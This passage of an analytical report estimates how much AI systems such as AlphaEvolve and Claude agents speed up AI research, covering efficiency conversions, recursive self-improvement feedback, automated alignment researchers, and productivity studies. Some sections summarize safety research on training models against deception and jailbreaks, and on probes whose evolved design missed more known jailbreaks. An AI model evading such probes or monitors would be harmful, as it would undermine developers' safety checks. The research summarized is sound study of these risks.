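| Instant | 5.3% |

Making the kernel ten times as fast would therefore save less than five times as much training time as the new tiling rule did. Larger savings have to come from other parts of the training program. If AlphaEvolve had sped up every operation in Gemini's training by 23%, total training time would have fallen by 19%.

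### Converting the percentages into days

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to reach a given level of AI performance. Cutting training time by 1% on the same chips multiplies it by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If it normally triples every year, the cut is worth

365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln(3) = 365 × 0.01005 / 1.0986 = 3.3 days

of progress. The formula uses logarithms because the growth compounds.

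The tripling is an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Other estimates differ widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates for all stages of training, 3.5× and 10× a year, and one for pretraining, 2.5× a year for the largest models and 1.5× for small ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a single scale to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, and its estimates are somewhat higher than those in earlier work.

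| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Value of a 1% cut in training time |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 9.0 days |
| 3× | 3.3 days |
| 6× | 2.0 days |
| 10× | 1.6 days |

The estimates vary so much partly because nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually calculate it as the improvement in AI capabilities that growth in computing doesn't explain, and they have little reliable data on the computing used for models since 2024. The 1% figure is also rounded, so the cut could equal 1.7 to 5 days of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

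Developers also increase the computing they use for training, by four to five times a year according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A 1% cut equals about 1.4 days of progress when both trends are counted together.

#### Days of growth in capacity

For the 0.7%, the natural comparison is with how fast Google's capacity grows. Fortune (2025) reports that Amin Vahdat, the head of Google's AI infrastructure, told employees the company must double its serving capacity every six months. At that pace, the scheduling rule is worth

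182.5 × ln(1.007) / ln(2) = 182.5 × 0.00698 / 0.693 = 1.8 days

This conversion is shakier than the one for the kernel because Vahdat was giving a target, and he also spoke of "the next 1000x in four to five years". Reaching that in four years would mean doubling every 4.8 months, which lowers the value to 1.5 days. Actual growth rates give similar results. Network World's *Q&A* with a Google executive says the company's data centers process seven times as many AI tokens (pieces of text) as a year earlier, which would make the gain worth 1.3 days. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, which would make the gain worth 2.1 days.

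A bigger problem is that these figures describe AI computing, while the scheduling rule applies to ordinary processors and memory. Serving capacity is Google's ability to answer requests to Gemini and other AI products, and the company's other computing capacity has probably grown more slowly. If that capacity grew by a hypothetical 20% a year, the 0.7% would equal two weeks of growth.

Vahdat also wants the extra serving capacity without higher costs or power use, according to TechRadar's *Google tells employees they need to double their work every 6 months*. Google can only do that by becoming more efficient, so gains of this kind are part of how it plans to reach its target. Adding them to the target would count them twice.

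### A higher level or a faster rate

A single 1% cut raises algorithmic efficiency once. Google reaches each later milestone about 3.3 days sooner, but the rate of progress stays the same. That lead disappears if engineers would have found the change later anyway. To speed up progress, AI systems have to keep finding gains every year beyond those people would find.

The table shows how many extra 1% cuts it would take to speed up a trend of 3× a year.

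| Extra 1% cuts per year | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Increase in pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03× | 0.9% |
| 12 | 3.38× | 11% |
| 52 | 5.06× | 48% |
| 109 | 9× | 100% |

If algorithmic efficiency already triples each year, doubling the pace means tripling it twice, so AlphaEvolve's extra gains would have to triple it once on their own. That would take 109 successive 1% cuts in training time, which together leave about a third of the original time. AlphaEvolve would have to produce one such cut every 3.3 days, and Google has published a figure for only one.

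A small increase in the pace would also be hard to detect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared the pace before and after several cutoff years from 2016 to 2020. It found a pronounced difference only for 2017, and its method wasn't sensitive enough to rule out smaller differences. An increase from 3.00× to 3.03× would be far too small to detect this way.

### Why the small figures could mislead

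Ordinary progress may consist largely of small gains, so needing 109 of them a year may be less absurd than it sounds. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study of the speedrun by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Over 82 steps, the contestants made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of 4.4% per step. Few of those steps would look important alone, but together they equal more than three years of progress at 3× a year.

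Google's own growth may be similar. In *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, a Chinese article about an interview with Vahdat, Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) reports that Vahdat thinks software improvements probably add at least as much capacity as new hardware. If software supplies half of each six-month doubling, Google needs a software gain of 41% every six months, equivalent to about 70 separate 1% improvements a year. Nobody outside Google knows how many of these improvements AI systems already find.

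Cheaper searches could raise that number by making smaller gains worth looking for. METR estimates that each 1% speedup in NanoGPT took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, with much of that time spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, 109 such gains would take one engineer about a year. METR calls the estimate very uncertain, and experiments on a large model like Gemini cost far more than on a tiny one like NanoGPT.

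The scale of Google's computing also makes a small percentage gain valuable. Zhang writes that the company expects to spend more than $200 billion on capital projects this year. If 0.7% more capacity reduced that bill by 0.7%, it would save $1.4 billion, though this is probably too high because the scheduling rule covers only processors and memory. Google clearly has a use for extra computing. Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, quotes the company's chief executive as saying that its cloud business gives up short-term revenue to support frontier AI development. But scale doesn't affect the conversion into days, which depends on the gain as a percentage, so a gain worth a billion dollars can still add less than two days of progress.

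The engineering time that AlphaEvolve saves is a better reason to think the percentages are too low. It reportedly reduced the work on the tiling rule from months to days, and the 1% doesn't include whatever the engineers did with the time saved. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. In their framework, an input's share of spending indicates how much research depends on it, so 10% more staff time would mean about 3% more research effort. If discoveries increased in proportion, this would speed up progress about as much as three extra 1% cuts a year.

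Finally, better models can change more of the training program. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that sometimes write whole files. A system that can redesign most of a training program isn't limited to speeding up one kernel that takes 5% of the running time.

### Diminishing returns and limits from hardware

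Improvements get harder to find as code gets better. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They write that many observers think agents so far get only the low-hanging fruit. If so, running the same agent for longer eventually stops helping, because it has picked everything within reach. A better model is like a taller robot, so it can find more gains.

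METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve the NanoGPT code, which people had already improved 78 times. At the average human cost, $10,000 would buy a speedup of about 4%. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions. However, the comparison slightly favors people because the human average includes the early years, when gains were easier.

Kernel speedups also have a fixed limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. If every kernel in a training program doubled in speed, the gain would equal about 230 days of progress at 3× a year, and it could not be repeated on the same chip. Other kinds of algorithmic progress have gone much further. They say that better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, of which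 kernels that began at 50% efficiency could have supplied only a factor of two.

This is why they expect AI to cause "growth spurts". Amdahl's law applies to an entire field of research as it does to a kernel. Suppose AI can improve the algorithms behind half of a model's training cost but not the other half. Making the first half ten times as efficient makes training as a whole only 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that half can make the whole twice as efficient. Progress speeds up for a while, then slows again unless AI learns to improve the rest.

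Hardware imposes other limits. Vahdat considers electricity the most fundamental constraint on building more capacity, according to Zhang, and a search program can't build the infrastructure to supply it. The executive whom Network World interviewed says Google starts designing new chips at least two years in advance, so a circuit that AlphaEvolve improves today won't speed up training for some time.

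Research also uses a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Even if AI systems produce many more ideas, testing them still takes computing. A faster kernel helps a little, because every experiment that uses it needs less computing time.

### Do the gains feed on themselves?

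A 1% gain could be worth more than 3.3 days if it led to a better model that then found further gains. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more researchers or more computing.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses Ho and colleagues' method to combine many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. A 1% gain passes through the feedback loop as follows:

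1. Multiplying a model's training computing by 2.72 adds about 6.5 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help just as much, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
2. The more capable model makes researchers more productive, by an amount that nobody has measured well.
3. The next improvement is harder to find. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which suggests that after a 1% gain, it takes about 1% more effort to keep up the same pace.

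The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 0.065 ECI points makes research at least 1% more productive, or about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has actually risen by about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% gain would make research about 0.6% more productive, which isn't enough to keep the acceleration going. To reach 15% per point, Claude would have had to make the staff roughly ten times as productive.

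Both numbers could easily be wrong. If algorithmic efficiency grows by 6× a year while research effort triples, the required figure falls from 15% to about 9%, the same as the estimate. If efficiency grows by 10× a year, the required figure falls to 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may now be growing much faster than 3× a year, which would raise the requirement. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

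The 9% is also probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their speedup, and note that research doesn't speed up in proportion to its staff because labor is only part of the cost of research. If labor's share is a third, making everyone four times as productive would increase research effort only about 1.6 times, which works out to 3% per ECI point. But the effect of each point seems to be growing, so an average over the past two years may understate the next model's effect.

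The calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI progress isn't yet accelerating on its own, and it is little help in predicting next year. Two of the researchers who did the calculation, writing for METR (2026), call the estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Fast progress doesn't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a separate model in which small improvements compound from one generation of AI systems to the next if the feedback is stronger than the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, progress can be rapid without compounding, and compounding can begin before anyone sees progress speed up.

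Google could use AlphaEvolve to help measure part of what is missing. It could give each new Gemini model the same kernels, starting code and search budget, and record how much faster the kernels become. The results would show how much optimization improves with each additional ECI point, at least for problems an evaluator can score.

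## Do gains on scored problems predict success in research that has no score?

AI systems have improved kernels, scheduling rules and compilers at AI developers, but much of AI research is unlike these scored tasks. So far, success on scored problems seems to predict that an AI system can do the engineering in an unscored research project, but not that it has the judgment to produce a good result.

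### What a scored search needs

AlphaEvolve could improve Gemini's tiling rule because timing the kernel gave a score quickly and with little compute, so the test could be repeated many times. The score was also trustworthy, since running time is almost exactly what Google wanted to reduce. The search only had to change a small piece of code. The other well-documented gains meet roughly the same conditions.

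Three important research tasks usually don't:

- **Choosing a question.** It may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and nobody sees what the researchers would have found if they had chosen another.
- **Designing a large experiment.** If a training run takes two months and costs millions of dollars, a developer can't try 1,000 versions of it. Tests on small models are much cheaper, but their results may not hold for large ones.
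- **Interpreting an unclear result.** When a new method fails, the idea may be wrong, or the experiment may have been too weak to show that it works. There is no answer key to check.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post on how the company's researchers use AI agents, divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Scored search mostly helps with building and running, while the three tasks above fall under deciding, designing and analyzing.

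### Research tasks with a score

With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

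The improvement between models is more informative than the speedup figure of 52. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup. Anthropic also doesn't say how much a person could speed up the code in a week instead of a day.

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 comes closer to research. Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, reaching 65% would close a quarter of the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the actual gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

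Anthropic calls this project open-ended because the agents designed every experiment themselves. They showed that they could work out how to reach a goal, which is more than AlphaEvolve did with the tiling rule. But people chose the problem and the scoring, so the agents didn't have to decide what the goal should be. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

#### Automated alignment researchers

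*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and posted the result where the other agents could read it.

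The team took unusual care over the score. It combined three to five benchmarks for the same behavior using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The team hid one more benchmark from the agents to use as a test.

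On all ten behaviors, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. A score that was easy to compute was enough for this kind of research only because people had already built several good benchmarks for each behavior.

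The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers couldn't use scores to revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. The comparison is better evidence for the value of fast feedback than for the agents' research ability.

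In a smaller experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Of these projects, this experiment is the closest to a developer's work on a leading model. But the agent had optimized for the audit itself, whereas Anthropic's training had to cover much more than the audit's ten behaviors.

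### When the score leaves something out

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design better probes, in a project where the score measured only part of the goal. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe has to catch these requests without raising false alarms, including on kinds of prompts that weren't in its training data.

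In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) started from an existing probe design and had AlphaEvolve try about 2,500 others. This scored search closed about half of the gap between the starting design's test error and the lowest error they thought a probe could achieve. The resulting design's performance was not significantly different from that of the team's own best design. AlphaEvolve also independently found one of the team's main ideas, judging a long prompt by its most suspicious part instead of by an average.

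The final evolved probe did worse than the starting design on known jailbreaks and very long harmless prompts, neither of which counted toward the score.

| Error on test prompts | Starting design | Evolved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |

An earlier probe from the same search missed 42.3% of the known jailbreaks. Each figure comes from a single trained probe, without a margin of error, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, a developer who looked only at the score would not have noticed a possible weakness against jailbreaks.

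The score was also noisy, because the same design can produce a better or worse probe depending on the random numbers used to start its training. Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the early progress came from selecting lucky runs. As a result, the test error improved less than expected from the score. They reduced the noise by training each design several times, which increased the compute needed for every evaluation.

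They recommend starting with a small search, checking measures that the search doesn't optimize, and finding out why those lag behind before running a larger one. They describe building and repairing the evaluator as a large overhead. Someone also has to know which other measures to check, and they can't learn that from the score.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

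Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate GPU budget. One question was whether developers can control a language model's personality traits by directly changing its internal numbers. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but none did.

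But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They had found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the work went wrong once those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such method could work. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five.

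Both agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and these reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never went back to look for a better approach, although each had more than half of its model budget left at the end.

The automated alignment researchers and the agents in the shadow evaluation both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. In the alignment project, the model cost about $4 per agent per hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, less than a third of what each agent in the shadow evaluation could spend. The failures in the shadow evaluation therefore probably weren't due to a weaker model or a smaller budget.

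But the projects also had different standards of success. The alignment agents only had to find methods that worked, and most of these built on published ones. For instance, 98% of their methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on an earlier technique. A conference reviewer looking for originality might have rejected many of these methods too. AI developers can make a lot of progress with unoriginal methods that work, so an agent whose paper is rejected could still be useful to them.

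#### How much weight two papers can bear

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leading members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team published the reviews so that others could check them, and the reviews describe flaws serious enough that bias is unlikely to explain both rejections.

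A repeat of the experiment on tables used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's agent software. This agent used a realistic dataset, an improvement, but again ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing original. It also spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days. The failure therefore isn't specific to one model or one piece of software.

The study has no human comparison. A good researcher with only six days might also have failed to produce a publishable paper, so the result doesn't show how far the agents are behind people working under the same limits. But the agents' unused budgets suggest that a shortage of resources wasn't their main problem.

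### How often OpenAI's agents need help

OpenAI's figures cover far more research work, but in much less detail. The company announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

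This count gives a quick correction the same weight as a completely new plan, so it doesn't show how much the agents depended on people. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable when measuring a success rate, but it removes many of the cases where it is hard to tell whether the research went well, and the agents may need more help on those.

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. The agents may plan badly, or researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves. A plan is also usually much shorter than the code that carries it out. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Its figures fit the pattern in the shadow evaluations, but they don't show whether the agents would choose badly if researchers left those decisions to them.

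### Will the gains spread?

#### The case that researchers can score more of their work

In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that much of what AI researchers do is jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. AI systems can already work independently for that long. Anthropic also argues, in a post that Clark co-wrote, that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

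AI judges might also provide scores for work that has none. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in a session with Claude. Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The judge preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

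The improvement suggests that research judgment can get better from one model to the next. But the test used moments where the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly at one moment in ten, a model that won 64% of those and 20% of the rest would have the better suggestion only 24% of the time. The judge also knew the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to guess the outcome of the model's.

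Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest two other ways to extend scoring in future research, but report no results for either. A system could turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test, or predict the result of a slow experiment so that agents don't have to run it. Both would widen the range of problems that a search can work on.

#### The case that the score is the hard part

On this view, people have done much of the difficult thinking by the time they have a good score. Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve put much effort into problem statements, and the alignment agents relied on benchmarks that other researchers had built. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each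 test would take so long.

Speed alone lets agents make many more attempts on scored problems than in research that has no score. The alignment agents tried about 150 methods for each behavior. Producing 150 papers under the shadow evaluation's terms would take 900 days of agents' work and up to $450,000 in model use, and experts would then need days to grade each paper.

A bad score can be worse than none because it can create false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that many tasks in alignment research produce results that people find hard to judge. Even without any AI system trying to deceive anyone, agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then wrongly believe that a model was safe. In the shadow evaluations, the graders caught the errors because they had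 spent months on the same questions, but most new research has no graders with that experience.

### Findings that would favor each side

It is unclear which argument is right, partly because nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that progress may not require agents to do the kind of work their study tested. Several studies could narrow the disagreement.

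| Study | Result that would suggest gains will spread | Result that would suggest they won't |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers grade a mix of good and bad papers | They agree with experts, even after agents have learned to please them | They accept papers that experts reject |
| New models repeat the shadow evaluations | Authors' grades rise along with scores on tasks like Anthropic's | Grades stay low while those scores keep rising |
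| Developers try methods from small tests on their largest models | Most of the improvement remains | Most of it disappears |
| OpenAI counts interventions in tasks with unclear outcomes | Agents need less help on these too | Agents need less help only when success is easy to check |

The study of AI reviewers would be the most useful, because a reliable reviewer could evaluate research that currently has no evaluator. Kirgis and colleagues note that developers could also use one to train models to do better research. Their experiment can't show whether such a reviewer exists. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so it might have rejected good ones too. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, which is a reason to doubt that AI reviewers are reliable.

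OpenAI's next goal should provide a more direct test. The company wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. If OpenAI announces success, the most informative evidence would be a list of the questions the system chose, including those that produced no useful results, with assessments by researchers who didn't build the system.

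## What do identifiable gains miss of everyday AI assistance?

Most AI help inside an AI developer comes during ordinary work, when engineers ask an assistant to write a script, explain an error or check a change. This help is neither a scored search nor a complete research project.

One incident at Anthropic shows why this diffuse assistance rarely leaves an attributable gain. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little background text. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. The saving may have been large, but it consisted entirely of avoided delay. Once the flag was off, the jobs ran as they had before the upgrade, so a before-and-after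 comparison of the code would show no improvement.

Other help saves too little time on each task to measure. If an assistant saves an engineer five minutes on each of 12 tasks a day, she gains an hour, but any one of those tasks could vary by five minutes anyway. She also often rewrites part of what the assistant suggests, so the result is the work of both.

Some AI-assisted work is new, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. Anthropic's staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and do cleanup that they had put off for years. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. This is close to an attributable gain because the fixes are identifiable and the old error rate is known. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But the company would hardly have paid someone to do that, so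 four years of salary is a poor estimate of what the fixes were worth.

### Two opposite errors

A list of published gains is therefore too short to measure AI's total contribution. It also makes the typical project look more successful than it is, because developers publish successes and seldom mention failures, as with AlphaEvolve's unreported attempts inside Google. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

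Suppose a company runs 40 AI searches for optimizations. Four of them each cut training costs by 1%, the others find nothing, and the company publishes only the four. Meanwhile, its AI assistants save as much as another 20 such cuts would, spread over thousands of small jobs. Someone who adds up the published gains counts only a sixth of AI's contribution. Someone who uses them to predict the next search's gain expects 1%, although the average search yielded 0.1%. These errors don't cancel out, because the first is about AI's total contribution and the second is about the gain from a single search.

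### Shares of code and research

Anthropic says that as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company considers the figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's code, and because the lines not credited to Claude include some that other software generated automatically.

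Even an exact figure for Claude's share of the code wouldn't show how much time it saves. If writing code used to take a quarter of an engineer's week and Claude now does 80% of it, she saves at most a fifth of her time, and less once she has checked the result. Counting lines also gives every line equal weight. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, but it fits on one line, so it would barely change the share.

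The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of public code, suggests that AI can write a large share of code while raising output much less. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in over 30 million commits (saved sets of code changes) by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised quarterly output by 3.6%. They measured output by counting code contributions, and their estimates appeared in January 2026, so they provide little evidence about the newest agents.

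Anthropic has built a separate index for research, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the level called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5.

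Outsiders can learn from this index who does the work, but not how much more research gets done. Suppose people carry on with 74 projects as before, and Claude adds 26 small ones that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Claude then leads 26% of the projects, although the company has gained only the small ones. The index can also miss a large benefit. If Claude helped people finish their 74 projects in half the time, its share would still be 26%.

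The number of agents at work is an even less useful guide. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports about 30,000 agents at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions that went to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems also rose, from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

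### What happens to output

A randomized trial can measure the effect of AI assistance more directly. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The developers had thought AI was saving them time.

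This result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers the new figures unreliable because developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The true speedup is therefore probably larger than the measured one, and it gets harder to measure as assistants become more useful.

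#### Twice as many pull requests

Observational studies avoid this problem but are worse at separating cause from coincidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests each engineer merges. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

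The raw figure also reflects other changes at the company, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers' output to remove changes that affected everyone. Their preferred estimate is an increase of 1.46 times. Two other methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with experience. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most companies'.

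The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring. He and colleagues had no measure of what the extra code accomplished.

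#### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at later stages of the process. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

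| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The closer a measure is to finished software, the smaller the effect. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months didn't. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In its simplest form, with equal weights, the formula behind this is

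output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the work that AI delivers to a given step and *H* is the human effort at that step, both starting at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Making *A* infinite raises it by only 26%, because the human effort has become the bottleneck.

The studies cover ordinary software, and AI research may differ. A training experiment can be useful to the person who ran it even if it never becomes a product. But review is also a bottleneck at AI developers. Anthropic says human code review has begun to delay its own work.

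#### Speed and value

Surveys cover work that counts of code miss, but respondents have to imagine a month without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for the three questions about the value of the work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Part of the gap arises because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. For example, a researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though the project hardly needs one.

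Even the estimates of value are probably too high in some cases. METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public results for two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know how badly people judged their speedup in the 2025 trial, reported lower gains than any other group. METR (2026) separately analyzed seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it, but warned that their overall productivity had risen by much less.

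### From saved labor to faster progress

Suppose that research output is the square root of labor times computing:

*R* = √(*L* × *C*)

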